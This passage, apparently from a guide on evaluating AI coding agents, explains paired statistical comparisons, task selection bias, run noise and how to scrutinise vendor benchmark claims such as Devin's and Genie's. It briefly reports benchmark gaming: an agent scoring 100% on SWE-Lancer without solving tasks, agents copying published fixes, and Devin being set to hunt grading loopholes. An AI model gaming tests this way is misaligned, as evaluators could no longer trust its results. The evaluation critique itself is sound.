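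In the invented example, about 10 of the baseline's 50 failures are on tasks that the baseline solves half the time. Up to 10 of the agent's 16 wins could be on those tasks, which would leave perhaps 6 wins on tasks that the baseline never solves.

### Choosing the tasks first, then running both systems again

The remedy is to select the tasks that the baseline fails in one set of attempts, discard those results, and run both systems on the tasks again. If the baseline now solves 5 of 50 such tasks and the agent solves 15, the agent's advantage is 10 tasks, not 15.

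The agent also needs new attempts at the 16 tasks that only it solved. Picking out those tasks selects for the agent's good luck as well as the baseline's bad luck, and rerunning the baseline alone would correct only for the baseline's bad luck.

Running the baseline more times at the selection stage filters out more of the tasks it can sometimes solve. If the team keeps only tasks that the baseline fails three times in a row, an average of 2 or 3 of the 20 uncertain tasks remain. Tasks with low success rates are harder to filter out, and one that the baseline solves 10% of the time has a 59% chance of remaining after five attempts. The fresh runs are still necessary to measure how often the baseline solves the remaining tasks.

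### What "cannot solve" means

Repeated failure puts an upper limit on a system's success rate, but the limit falls slowly as failures accumulate. A system that solves a task 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ten failures in ten attempts therefore put the limit at about 26%, with 95% confidence. After n failures in n attempts, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

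| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For the price of one attempt by the example's agent, the baseline could make seven. If its success rate were 26%, it would have an 88% chance of solving the task at least once in those seven attempts, so ten failures are not quite enough to rule out the cheaper alternative.

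Showing that the baseline's average success rate on a group of tasks is low takes far fewer attempts per task than showing that its rate on a single task is low. If the baseline fails ten fresh attempts at each of 40 tasks, its average success rate across them is at most about 0.75%. Its rate on one of the tasks could still be 26%, but few of the others could have a rate that high.

Even 299 failures are evidence only about the conditions tested. A different prompt might point the model to the right file, and a longer time limit might let it finish a slow test suite. It is therefore more useful to claim that "with this prompt and these tools, and at most $0.40 per attempt, the baseline solves this task less than 5% of the time" than that "the baseline cannot solve this task".

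The budget can also change which system looks most capable. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tests 12 agents on 48 computer-science research tasks and finds that the leader depends on how much each run may cost. On 16 of the tasks, no agent passed, but each agent had only one attempt per task. These failures are good evidence that the tasks are hard, but they don't show much about what any one agent could do with ten attempts.

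Evaluators also have to decide how to count attempts that hit a limit on steps or output. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the benchmark. It excluded and reran these attempts, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model does when it finishes, but a buyer pays for unfinished attempts too. If Opus's 27 attempts had counted as zero, and were spread over tasks of average difficulty, it would have lost about 3.6 points, its whole lead over GPT-6 Astra.

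In the same benchmark, which model solves more tasks depends on how often it has to succeed. Opus earned full marks at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks on all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. Opus is the better choice for a user with a good checker and money for several attempts, while a user who will accept the first patch might prefer Astra.

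Evaluators should read a task that every system keeps failing before calling it hard, because the task itself may be faulty. OpenAI audited Verified tasks that o3 had struggled with in 64 runs and found that more than half were faulty. Evaluators should also check any task that only the agent solves, since the agent may have found the published fix.

### Comparing the systems task by task

Because both systems attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. In the example, both solved 46 tasks and both failed 34, so those 80 tasks don't favour either system. The agent alone solved 16 of the other 20, and the baseline alone solved 4. If the systems were equally good, each of these 20 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability that 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 4. That probability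 is about 1.2% (p = 0.012), so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

The test doesn't show how large the lead is. The agent is ahead by 12 tasks in 100, or 12 points. If b and c are the numbers of one-sided wins and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of that difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error is 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the agent's lead is probably between about 4 and 20 points. In the example, each additional solved task could cost from about $13 to more than $70.

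If an evaluator ignored the pairing and treated 50% and 62% as scores from two unrelated sets of tasks, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 26 points and include zero. Most of the extra width comes from the possibility that one system received easier tasks, which can't have happened here because both systems attempted the same tasks.

Vrdoljak and colleagues' results show the same benefit. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, with intervals of about four points on either side that overlap. Compared task by task, Fable leads by 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Pairing doesn't always settle the matter, though. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 9.7. (These scores include partial credit, so they aren't resolve rates.)

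Snorkel AI compared Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 on a selected set of coding tasks. Both solved 18, Opus alone solved 5, Fable alone solved 2, and neither solved 2. The exact test on the seven tasks that only one model solved gives a p-value of about 0.45, so two equally good models would often produce a split at least this uneven.

A low p-value supports the claim that the agent solves more tasks on average in one attempt. That could be true even if the agent were only more reliable on tasks that both systems can solve, so a low p-value also doesn't mean that all 16 of the agent's wins are new capability. Finding out which tasks the baseline can't solve requires the repeated attempts.

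### Why more attempts don't replace more tasks

Repeated attempts show how reliably a system solves particular tasks, but not how it would do on others. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 attempts, but they cover only ten tasks, which eight systems each attempted eight times.

Specific Labs licensed the code for its tasks from companies, so agents can't find the solutions online. The tasks also include work that few public benchmarks test, such as repairing an invoicing service that charges no tax. The repair has to account for businesses that set their own rate, businesses that need one from an outside tax service, and customers who are exempt.

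The test has only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 38.8% and GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 33.8%, a difference of 4 successes in 80 attempts, or half a task. If each of Fable's 80 attempts were independent evidence of how it handles company code, its score would have a margin of error of about 11 points. If Fable instead solves each task almost always or almost never, the test has produced only ten independent results, and the margin is about 30 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Even the 22.5-point gap between Fable and the last-placed system, GPT-5.6 Sol, could come mostly from two or three tasks that happen to suit Fable.

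*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats an evaluation as two levels of sampling: first the evaluator draws tasks, then the system makes attempts at each one. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / k) / n

More attempts reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In the invented baseline, the variance between tasks is 0.20 and the average variance within them is 0.05. The table shows the resulting uncertainty in its score of 50%.

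| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Vrdoljak and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Rerunning the models on the same 100 tasks would shift their scores by only 0.4 to 1.9 points either way, but the margins of error that account for the choice of tasks are 3.3 to 5.5 points. A leaderboard that reports only the smaller margins makes its ranking look much more reliable than it is.

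Repeats are more valuable when two systems are compared task by task, because pairing has already removed much of the variation in difficulty. If the example's agent varies as much from run to run as the baseline, ten attempts per task would narrow the margin of error on its 12-point lead from about 8.4 points to 6.1. Spending the same money on 1,000 tasks would narrow it to 2.7. Repeats are also the only way to establish that a particular task is beyond the baseline. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each combination of agent and model on a single task, which is a good way to study how much runs vary but not to choose an agent for other work.

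### Tasks from the same repository

Tasks may not be independent even when they are all different. A model that learned a lot about Django during training may do better on every Django task, and a scaffold that can't run a project's tests may do worse on all of that project's tasks. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) reports that 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are Django tasks, so a lead on that benchmark may come mostly from Django.

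Statisticians estimate how much information is lost when tasks share a repository with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the correlation between results in the same repository. Deng and colleagues took SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks from 11 repositories, about 66 from each. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be about 4.3, and the 731 tasks would carry as much information as 171 independent ones. When two systems are compared on the same tasks, ρ is the correlation between the differences in their results, which may be lower than the correlation between each system's own scores.

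Newer benchmarks spread their tasks across more repositories. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 repositories, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has 100 from 87 projects, so the loss should be small for both. With an older benchmark, the evaluator can calculate the interval by resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks. This works poorly with only 11 repositories, but it will show whether a lead depends on one of them.

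Tasks from a single benchmark also share a style and a way of grading, which may suit some models more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows mathematically that even an unlimited number of tasks from the same benchmark can't remove this effect. Suppose the effect has half as much variance as the real differences between models. With one benchmark, at most 67% of the variance in scores can then reflect real differences. Splitting the tasks between two benchmarks raises the maximum to 80%. The same argument applies to testing with only one scaffold. A buyer with a single codebase has less need for breadth, because they want to know which system suits that code.

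### How noisy the scores are

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run noise most thoroughly. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 Verified tasks, making 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to 0 didn't reliably reduce it.

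At that level of noise, each system needs about nine full runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. A one-point improvement takes 36 runs and a five-point improvement takes two. These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so nine runs could show that one system is two points better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would be better on a different set of tasks.

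The noise depends on the system and the tasks, and it is smaller when the system's score is near 0% or 100%. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the standard deviation was only about one point with four attempts at each of 128 tasks, because the small model never solved most of them.

The test machines can affect scores as much as luck does. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different limits on computing resources, and scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and most generous limits (p < 0.01), according to *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) explains that resources up to three times each task's specification mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model's work. Above that level, agents solved tasks they couldn't solve with fewer resources.

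Machine limits can bias a comparison between an agent and a model that gives a single answer without tools. The agent may crash on a small machine when it runs a large test suite, while the model only has to return text. Giving both the same small machine would be formally equal but would penalise the agent. The evaluator should choose limits that match the machines developers will use, and publish those limits.

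Some tasks may not run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. In a paired comparison, the evaluator should drop such a task for both systems. If only the agent fails to run, the reason matters, because a product that can't start in a team's environment has a real fault.

### How many tasks are enough?

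The number of tasks needed depends on the smallest lead that would change the decision. The table shows roughly how many independent tasks give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It assumes that the two systems get different results on 20% of the tasks, as in the example, and that each makes one attempt per task.

| Real lead | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 12 points | 107 |
| 10 points | 155 |
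| 5 points | 630 |
| 2 points | 3,900 |

Even a trial with 100 tasks would miss a real 12-point lead about one time in four. A non-significant result from 30 tasks is therefore weak evidence against a real lead, and the team should look at the confidence interval before concluding that the agent isn't worth buying.

Teams should set the threshold before they see any results. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark records in different orders and finds that the answer depends on how an evaluator defines the decision. Asking whether the agent beats the baseline by a required margin is different from asking whether the baseline beats the agent by that margin. The replays show how small a sample would have agreed with the full record, but they can't predict results on future tasks.

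### The best of many configurations

Trying many configurations and reporting the best one creates another selection error. If a team runs ten identical copies of the invented baseline on the 100 tasks, their average score will be 50%, but the best of the ten will score about 53% or 54% by luck. If the ten copies instead use different but equally good prompts, the team may believe it has found a better prompt.

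Choosing the best result for each task exaggerates the gain much more. Zhao and colleagues ran three small models in six scaffolds, with one attempt at each of 100 tasks per pairing. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks in its best scaffold and 79 in at least one of the six. The other two models gained 11 and 10 tasks when counted the same way. These gains may come from the scaffolds' different strengths or from having six attempts at each task, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. Bjarnason and colleagues found a gain of about the same size from repeated attempts alone, as five attempts in one unchanged scaffold raised Devstral-2 from 63.5% to 76.2%.

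As with hard tasks, a team can remedy this by comparing many prompts or scaffolds on one set of tasks, then running only the winner and the baseline on tasks that played no part in the choice. *Contain, Conform, Compare* follows its screening runs with confirmation runs and includes the baseline in both, so day-to-day changes in server performance affect the baseline as well as the candidates.

If the team tests several systems against the baseline, it also needs a stricter significance threshold for each comparison. Twenty comparisons between equally good systems will produce one "significant" difference on average at the 5% level. Vrdoljak and colleagues use the Holm correction, which adjusts the p-values for the number of comparisons.

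### Hard subsets

Tasks that every system solves add cost without helping to distinguish the systems, so it makes sense to focus on harder ones. Four models score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE but span 34.8 points on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which selected tasks that frontier models found difficult. Partial credit and differences in scaffolding may account for some of that spread. SWE-Bench Pro V2's Hard split also separates models that score close together on the full set.

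But selecting tasks that one model failed puts that model at a disadvantage, and fresh runs remove only the part that comes from luck. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve 60 of 100 tasks. They have 45 of these in common, and each solves 15 that the other can't. If an evaluator keeps only the 40 tasks that A fails, A will score 0% every time and B will score 37.5%, even though the two models are equally good on the full set. Models from the same family as A may also be at a disadvantage, since they are likely to have similar weaknesses.

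Task writers for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* tried each task five times with Claude Opus 5 while building it. Any selection based on those results could lower the scores of later Claude models, although Opus 5.5 still came first. More generally, low scores on a benchmark filtered this way partly reflect the filter, so they aren't an estimate of how often the same models would fail at ordinary work.

It would be fairer to choose the hard tasks without using the compared systems' results, such as by engineers' estimates of how long each task takes or by failures of unrelated models. Selecting the baseline's failures is still legitimate if the question is whether the agent can solve tasks that the baseline can't. But it can't show which system is better overall, because it leaves out every task that the baseline solves and the agent fails. In the example, the agent solved 32% of the baseline's 50 failures,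 but its lead over the whole set was only 12 points, partly because it failed four tasks that the baseline solved.

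## What unpublished vendor results can show

Most of the tests in the last two sections need records of individual attempts, but a vendor's launch post may give a buyer only a video, a percentage and a footnote. How much a buyer can learn from these depends mainly on what the vendor lets outsiders inspect. The table assumes that everything the vendor says is true.

| What outsiders can inspect | What follows if the vendor is honest | What they still don't know |
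|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | The agent did this task at least once | How many other tasks and attempts failed, and whether a person helped |
| A score without a method | Some configuration of the agent reached this score | The choice of tasks, the model, the number of attempts and the cost |
| A score with a method | The agent reached this score under the stated conditions | Whether the passing patches are correct, and what the vendor overlooked |
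| Patches and logs | Anyone can regrade the patches and see how the agent produced them | Whether the vendor discarded other runs |
| A re-run by an outsider | Someone else can get about the same score | Whether the tasks resemble the buyer's work |

A demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Cognition's March 2024 launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, shows the agent doing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork, debugging code for a computer-vision model and compiling a report. An agent that succeeds at only one job in ten has an 88% chance of completing at least one of 20. To judge Devin's reliability, a viewer would need to know how many jobs Cognition tried.

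A single success can still be good evidence of capability in the strict sense. If no cheaper system can do the task in any reasonable number of tries, and nobody helped the agent, one video is enough to prove that the agent can do it.

### Devin's launch score

The same post gave a score on SWE-bench, and Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained how the company got it. Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks, or 13.86%. It received only the issue and the repository, and had 45 minutes per task with no human input. Cognition removed later changes from the project history and checked the successful runs by hand for copied fixes. It also released Devin's patches and its grading software.

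The 570 tasks were a random quarter of the benchmark. Testing only a quarter matters little, because the margin of error is under three points either way.

The baselines are a bigger problem. Cognition compared Devin with the original SWE-bench results for Claude 2, which gave a single answer to each problem. Devin therefore looks seven times as good as Claude 2 working from files found by search (1.96%) and three times as good as Claude 2 given the correct files (4.80%). Cognition acknowledged that neither setup was strictly comparable and used the stronger baseline in its chart.

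Cognition didn't say which model or models Devin used, so the lead could come from a better model, from the agent loop, or from something particular to Devin. A few weeks later, the free scaffold SWE-agent scored 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo, within Devin's margin of error, which suggests that anything particular to Devin added little.

Cognition also reported that 72% of Devin's successful runs took more than ten minutes, and suggested that the ability to iterate had helped. That may be right, but the figure is poor evidence for it, because a slow agent can spend ten minutes on a bug that a single answer would have fixed. Testing the idea would require comparing Devin's results with the same model's single answers to the same tasks.

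In one of Cognition's side experiments, Devin could see the hidden tests and passed 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Cognition said this result wasn't comparable with other SWE-bench scores. If a less careful vendor had published the 23% without that explanation, readers couldn't have known that the agent had seen the tests.

The released patches let outsiders repeat the grading, but without full logs they have to trust Cognition's check for copied fixes. Patches can also be reused in other research. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the study in which maintainers rejected about half of the passing patches, used patches that Epoch AI had stored from its own evaluations, so the researchers didn't have to run any agents.

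### A month with Devin at Answer.AI

In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe how their team at the research lab Answer.AI used Devin on its own work. Their first task was to copy data from the note-taking app Notion into a Google spreadsheet. Devin finished in about an hour and needed only a few minutes of human attention. It also did well on another early task, writing a program to track the positions of planets.

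Over the month, the team recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results across 20 tasks. The first two tasks succeeded, but only one of the other 18 clearly did. If the team had stopped after the first two, it would have had only successes to show.

The 15% success rate is close to Devin's SWE-bench score, but this is a coincidence. The team chose its own tasks, many of which did not involve fixing issues, and judged the results itself. With 20 tasks, the true rate could be between about 3% and 38%. Devin had probably also changed since its launch.

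The trial is more useful for showing how much time a failed attempt can waste, which the benchmark leaves out. Devin spent more than a day on a task that was impossible because the hosting service Railway didn't support it, and invented features that Railway doesn't have. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. SWE-bench counts such a failure as zero, but here the team would have been better off without the agent. The team also couldn't predict which tasks would succeed, so it couldn't reserve Devin for those.

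The team didn't give all 20 tasks to another tool, so the trial had no fixed baseline. The team did finish one failed task step by step in Cursor, and thought a single call to a language model might have done as well as Devin on a security review. The trial is reasonable evidence that Devin was a poor fit for this team, but much weaker evidence that a cheaper system would have solved more tasks.

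*Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) reaches a different verdict. In it, an engineer at Liquid AI who at first found Devin disappointing explains why the company kept its subscription. The engineer had learned to expect Devin to do 30–50% of the work and to split large functions into pieces that were easier to test. The Answer.AI team might have recorded many such half-finished jobs as failures. The two accounts could both be accurate, because the Answer.AI team counted finished tasks while the engineer was describing saved effort.

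### Genie: patches without the working

In August 2024, the British startup Cosine announced that its agent Genie had resolved 30.08% of SWE-bench. Cosine's *Technical Report* put the previous best at 19% and GPT-4's score at 1.31%, which makes Genie look 23 times as good as GPT-4. Cosine's *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* included a fairer baseline of 12–15% for GPT-4 with an agent loop. Genie's score was only two to two and a half times as high as that.

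Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's design, because Genie's model and scaffold both differed from the baseline's. Cosine had trained a long-context OpenAI model for Genie on records of how engineers work.

SWE-bench had recently begun to require each entry's full working process as well as its final patches. Cosine refused to share Genie's working process because it would have revealed the company's method to competitors, so Genie stayed off the official leaderboard. Cosine published the patches instead and invited people to verify them.

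Regrading those patches can confirm that they pass, and extra tests can find mistakes the benchmark missed. But the patches don't show how the agent produced them. A system that writes 40 candidates and submits one, as Agentless does, submits the same kind of file as a system that writes only one. Copied fixes are also hard to detect without a log. Cosine gave the share of each programming language in its training data but not the number of attempts or the cost per task. It did contrast Genie with systems that "oversample" from several models, which suggests that Genie made few attempts.

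Cosine had a sensible commercial reason for secrecy, and its refusal isn't evidence of cheating. But because of that refusal, readers can't tell from the 30.08% result whether Genie would beat a cheaper model with the same budget.

Requirements have since become stricter. According to *experiments by SWE-bench*, SourcePulse's summary of the project's rules, entries need readable reasoning traces but not source code. Since 18 November 2025, the Verified leaderboard has accepted only academic and research teams with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications, so a commercial product's absence from recent listings is no reason for suspicion.

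In May 2025, Pullen (2025), Cosine's chief executive, announced Genie 2 with a state-of-the-art result on a different benchmark, SWE-Lancer. Two months later, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reported that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without resolving any tasks. There is no sign that Genie 2 exploited this weakness, but when a vendor publishes only a score, without logs, nobody else can check whether a newly discovered fault affected it. Zhu and colleagues also found shortcomings in how results were reported for all ten benchmarks they assessed, so the problem isn't confined to vendors.

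### What the footnotes change

Even when a vendor describes how it obtained a score, readers need the footnotes to interpret it. The footnotes may cover omitted tasks, extra attempts or unusual scaffolds, some of which matter much more than others.

Omitting tasks usually has a limited effect on a score, and a reader can calculate the worst case. A system that solves 70% of the 477 Verified tasks OpenAI used for o3 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. The actual effect can be far smaller. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks and calculates that omitting the other 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the Bash Only leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. It also notes that Anthropic repaired the problem tasks and used all 500 for later releases. Omissions are more worrying if the vendor chose them after seeing the results.

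Making several attempts and selecting one can matter much more, because the buyer has to pay for all the attempts and the selection. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) describes an entry by ByteDance's agent TRAE that scored 70.4% on Verified. Three models wrote patches and a fourth, o1, selected one. Another entry, AgentScope, scored 63.4% by running Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times and having an open model choose the best result.

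These results are legitimate because each system submitted one patch without seeing the hidden tests, but it would be unfair to compare them with a single run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The buyer should also ask whether the product on sale makes all those attempts by default. Martinez and Franch point out that the product associated with a leaderboard entry may not be the exact software the vendor tested.

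Some entries give even less information. A later study, *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), examined 133 entries on the Verified leaderboard up to September 2025. It classified 51 as closed source and found 18 that named no model. The best of those 18 scored 65.8%. A reader can't tell whether such a system has an impressive scaffold or a better model.

Footnotes about rivals' scores deserve as much attention. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports the best result for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Sonnet 4.6 across three scaffolds, including Cognition's own Devin. This favours the rivals. If scores vary between runs by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of three equally good scaffolds will score about 1.3 points above their average by chance.

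Cognition took the score for the older Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, so its comparison combines measurements by two companies whose settings may differ. Cognition also reports reading hundreds of logs and fixing faults such as inconsistent time limits and graders that ran out of memory. Such faults can easily lower a score, and a vendor has a stronger incentive to find the ones that affect its own product. A buyer should check whether the vendor examined its rivals' failures as closely as its own.

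Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* includes a better-controlled comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in both Verdent's own agent and Claude Code on the same 100 randomly chosen tasks. But a real lead can easily go undetected in a sample of that size, and Verdent presumably knew how to configure its own agent better than its competitor's.

### "Devin writes 89% of our code"

By 2026, vendors were also citing their own use of their products. The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* reports Cognition's statement that Devin writes 89% of the company's code. If this is true, Devin is clearly useful to Cognition's engineers, because a company could hardly produce most of its code with a tool that works as rarely as Devin did for Answer.AI.

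However, the figure isn't a success rate. It could include code that Devin rewrote after an engineer had specified it in detail and rejected it twice. If an engineer decides what to build, divides the job into small tasks and reviews every change, Devin could write 89% of the code while doing perhaps half of the work, which would fit the Liquid AI engineer's experience.

Cognition's staff also know the product unusually well and may care less about its price than a customer would. Most importantly, the 89% has no baseline, and a minimal loop with the same model might have written just as much.

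### What secrecy can justify

Vendors have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Private tasks are harder for agents to memorise or look up. A vendor that tests its agent on customers' repositories usually can't release the tasks or patches, because the customers own the code. A private test may even be better evidence than a public one, if the vendor ran it properly.

Neither reason justifies withholding the number of tasks, how the vendor chose them, the model version, the number of attempts or the total cost. The vendor could also publish a table of passes and failures with anonymous task labels, which would reveal no code. Stanford's AIMS lab publishes a table of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, covering 134 systems on 500 tasks. Readers can use such a table to count the tasks that only one system solved and to compare two systems task by task.

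Protecting a method from competitors, as Cosine did, may be good for the vendor's business, but it doesn't make the score more reliable. A vendor with this concern could let an independent evaluator read the logs under a confidentiality agreement.

### FrontierCode as a test case

Cognition has a good reason to keep FrontierCode's tasks private, but it also has an obvious conflict of interest because it owns the benchmark, sells Devin and trains its own models. *More Devins in More Places* stresses Cognition's independence on the grounds that it works with all the major model developers. Customers can use rival models inside Devin, so Cognition can earn money whichever model ranks first, but a high rank for its own model would still be good advertising.

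Cognition could also influence the results unintentionally. Its researchers review every task, and their idea of good code may shape both the benchmark and the company's models. Lu and colleagues write that they asked Devin to look for ways to cheat the grading criteria, so the company's agent has worked with material from the benchmark. This is a sensible way to find loopholes, but outsiders can't check whether the company kept records of those sessions out of later training.

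The launch post also makes a claim that readers can't verify. Near the top, it reports that FrontierCode's rate of false positives (wrong patches that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Further down, however, it uses the same 81% for all grading errors, including correct patches that fail, and compares FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". FrontierCode may well be more accurate than Pro, whose original version had many faults, but this figure is weak evidence of that.

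Cognition's own model, SWE-2, provides a rough check for favouritism. It scored 50.0% on version 1.1, third among the eight models Cognition compared, and 23.9% on version 2.0, where it came sixth. LLM Reference's *SWE-2* records that Cognition ran the version 1.1 test itself, in Devin and at maximum effort.

Version 2.0's harder tasks seem to have sharply lowered the scores of all but the two strongest models. SWE-2 fell by 26.1 points, Kimi K3 by 26.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 24.6. Since the last two aren't Cognition models, SWE-2's similar fall gives little reason to think that Cognition had tuned it to the older tasks.

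Kimi K3 is an especially useful comparison because Cognition built SWE-2 on it, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If Cognition's additional training had mainly taught SWE-2 the answers to the old tasks, the lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

This doesn't rule out a subtler advantage, since training that suits FrontierCode's general style of grading would help on both versions. The scaffold may also account for part of the lead, because SWE-2 ran in Devin and Kimi K3 may not have. SWE-2 also lost ground to Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, all of which it had beaten on version 1.1. A better test would run SWE-2 and Kimi K3 in the same scaffold on private tasks that Cognition had no part in building.

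Cognition does deserve some credit for publishing a version on which its own model ranks sixth. It could have kept reporting version 1.1.

### Running the benchmark or copying the score

Artificial Analysis provides the strongest outside evidence. It has access to the 132 private tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 and runs them itself, with three attempts at each. It uses Cognition's tests, grading criteria and checks for cheating, but chose GPT-6 Luna to judge code quality. Errors, timeouts and safety refusals score zero.

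Under this arrangement, Cognition can't favour itself by discarding a bad run, giving its own agent more attempts or leaving out a task. If Artificial Analysis finds roughly the same ranking, selective reporting is unlikely to explain the original scores. Small differences are harder to interpret because the choice of judge can affect the scores.

The re-run can't correct a bias in the tasks themselves. If Cognition's criteria reward a style of code that Devin happens to produce, the re-run will reproduce that advantage. Artificial Analysis also uses cheating checks that come from Cognition. Each test makes the tasks a little less private, because the agent has to send parts of them to the company that hosts its model.

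Those tasks do have some protection against copied answers. Cognition reports that in 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference patch differs from the change the project originally merged. An agent that finds the original fix may therefore still fail.

Other websites add less evidence than they appear to. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode 1.1 but takes the scores from Cognition's leaderboard, and says so. LLM Reference marks SWE-2's 50.0% as "confirmed", but it checked the number against Cognition's published data. The same score on three sites may therefore come from a single measurement. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard avoids this confusion by marking the results its own team has reproduced.

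### Questions for a vendor

- Which tasks did the vendor leave out, and when did it decide? If it dropped a few for technical reasons, count them as failures to get the lowest possible score. If it chose the tasks after seeing the results, treat the score as a demonstration.
- How many attempts did the agent make at each task, and what selected the final patch? If it made several, the baseline needs the same budget. If a person selected the patch, the cost should include that person's time.
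- Which model, effort setting and scaffold produced the score, and can a customer buy that configuration? If the model is newer than the baseline's, the lead may have little to do with the agent. If the configuration isn't for sale, the score belongs to a different product.
- What did the whole test cost, including failures and selection? Without this figure, a buyer can't calculate the cost per solved task, or judge whether a cheaper system could have matched the result.
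- Could the agent use the internet or ask a person for help? If it had web access and the tasks were public, the score needs a review of the logs. If a person helped, it measures the two of them together.
- Will the vendor share passes and failures for each task, under anonymous labels if necessary? With these, a buyer can see which tasks only the agent solved. If the vendor refuses, confidential code is a poor excuse.
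- Has anyone outside the company run the test? A re-run makes selective reporting much less likely, while a copied score leaves the evidence where it was.

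## Running a trial on your own code

A team can build a private benchmark from a few months of its own merged changes, much as SWE-bench was built from public ones. Several companies published trials like this in 2026, and other teams can learn as much from their mistakes as from their results.

### Write down the decision first

Before seeing any results, the team should write down which decision they will inform, such as whether to replace its minimal loop with a vendor's product for all bug fixes. It also needs to know the smallest lead in tasks solved that would justify the price. If the agent costs $3 more per task than the baseline and each unsolved task takes $60 of an engineer's time, the agent has to solve 5 more tasks per hundred to pay for itself. Reliably detecting a lead that small can take over 600 tasks, so a team with 100 should expect an uncertain answer.

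Without a written rule, people can pick whichever measure favours the tool they already like. The health-care company Fullscript compared three Claude models on the software it uses to interpret patients' lab results, and the models scored so closely that their ranking depended on the statistic. A final report whose main measure doesn't appear in the plan is a warning sign.

### Sample finished tasks, including the dull ones

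The tasks should be a random sample of recent work, with each kind of work in roughly its usual proportion. Fullscript sorted six months of merged changes by the part of the system they touched, then chose 36 tasks from eight groups. Of these, 23 needed code and 13 needed something else, such as a code review or a design plan.

All three models did well on one group of routine tasks, so those tasks didn't help tell them apart. Such tasks still belong in the trial because the team will pay to run the agent on them too. If an agent leads by 20 points on the hardest third of the work and ties on the rest, its overall lead is under 7 points.

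Asking developers to nominate tasks can also skew the sample. METR (2026) ran an experiment in which developers submitted their own tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concluded that the experiment did not reliably measure how much AI speeds developers up.

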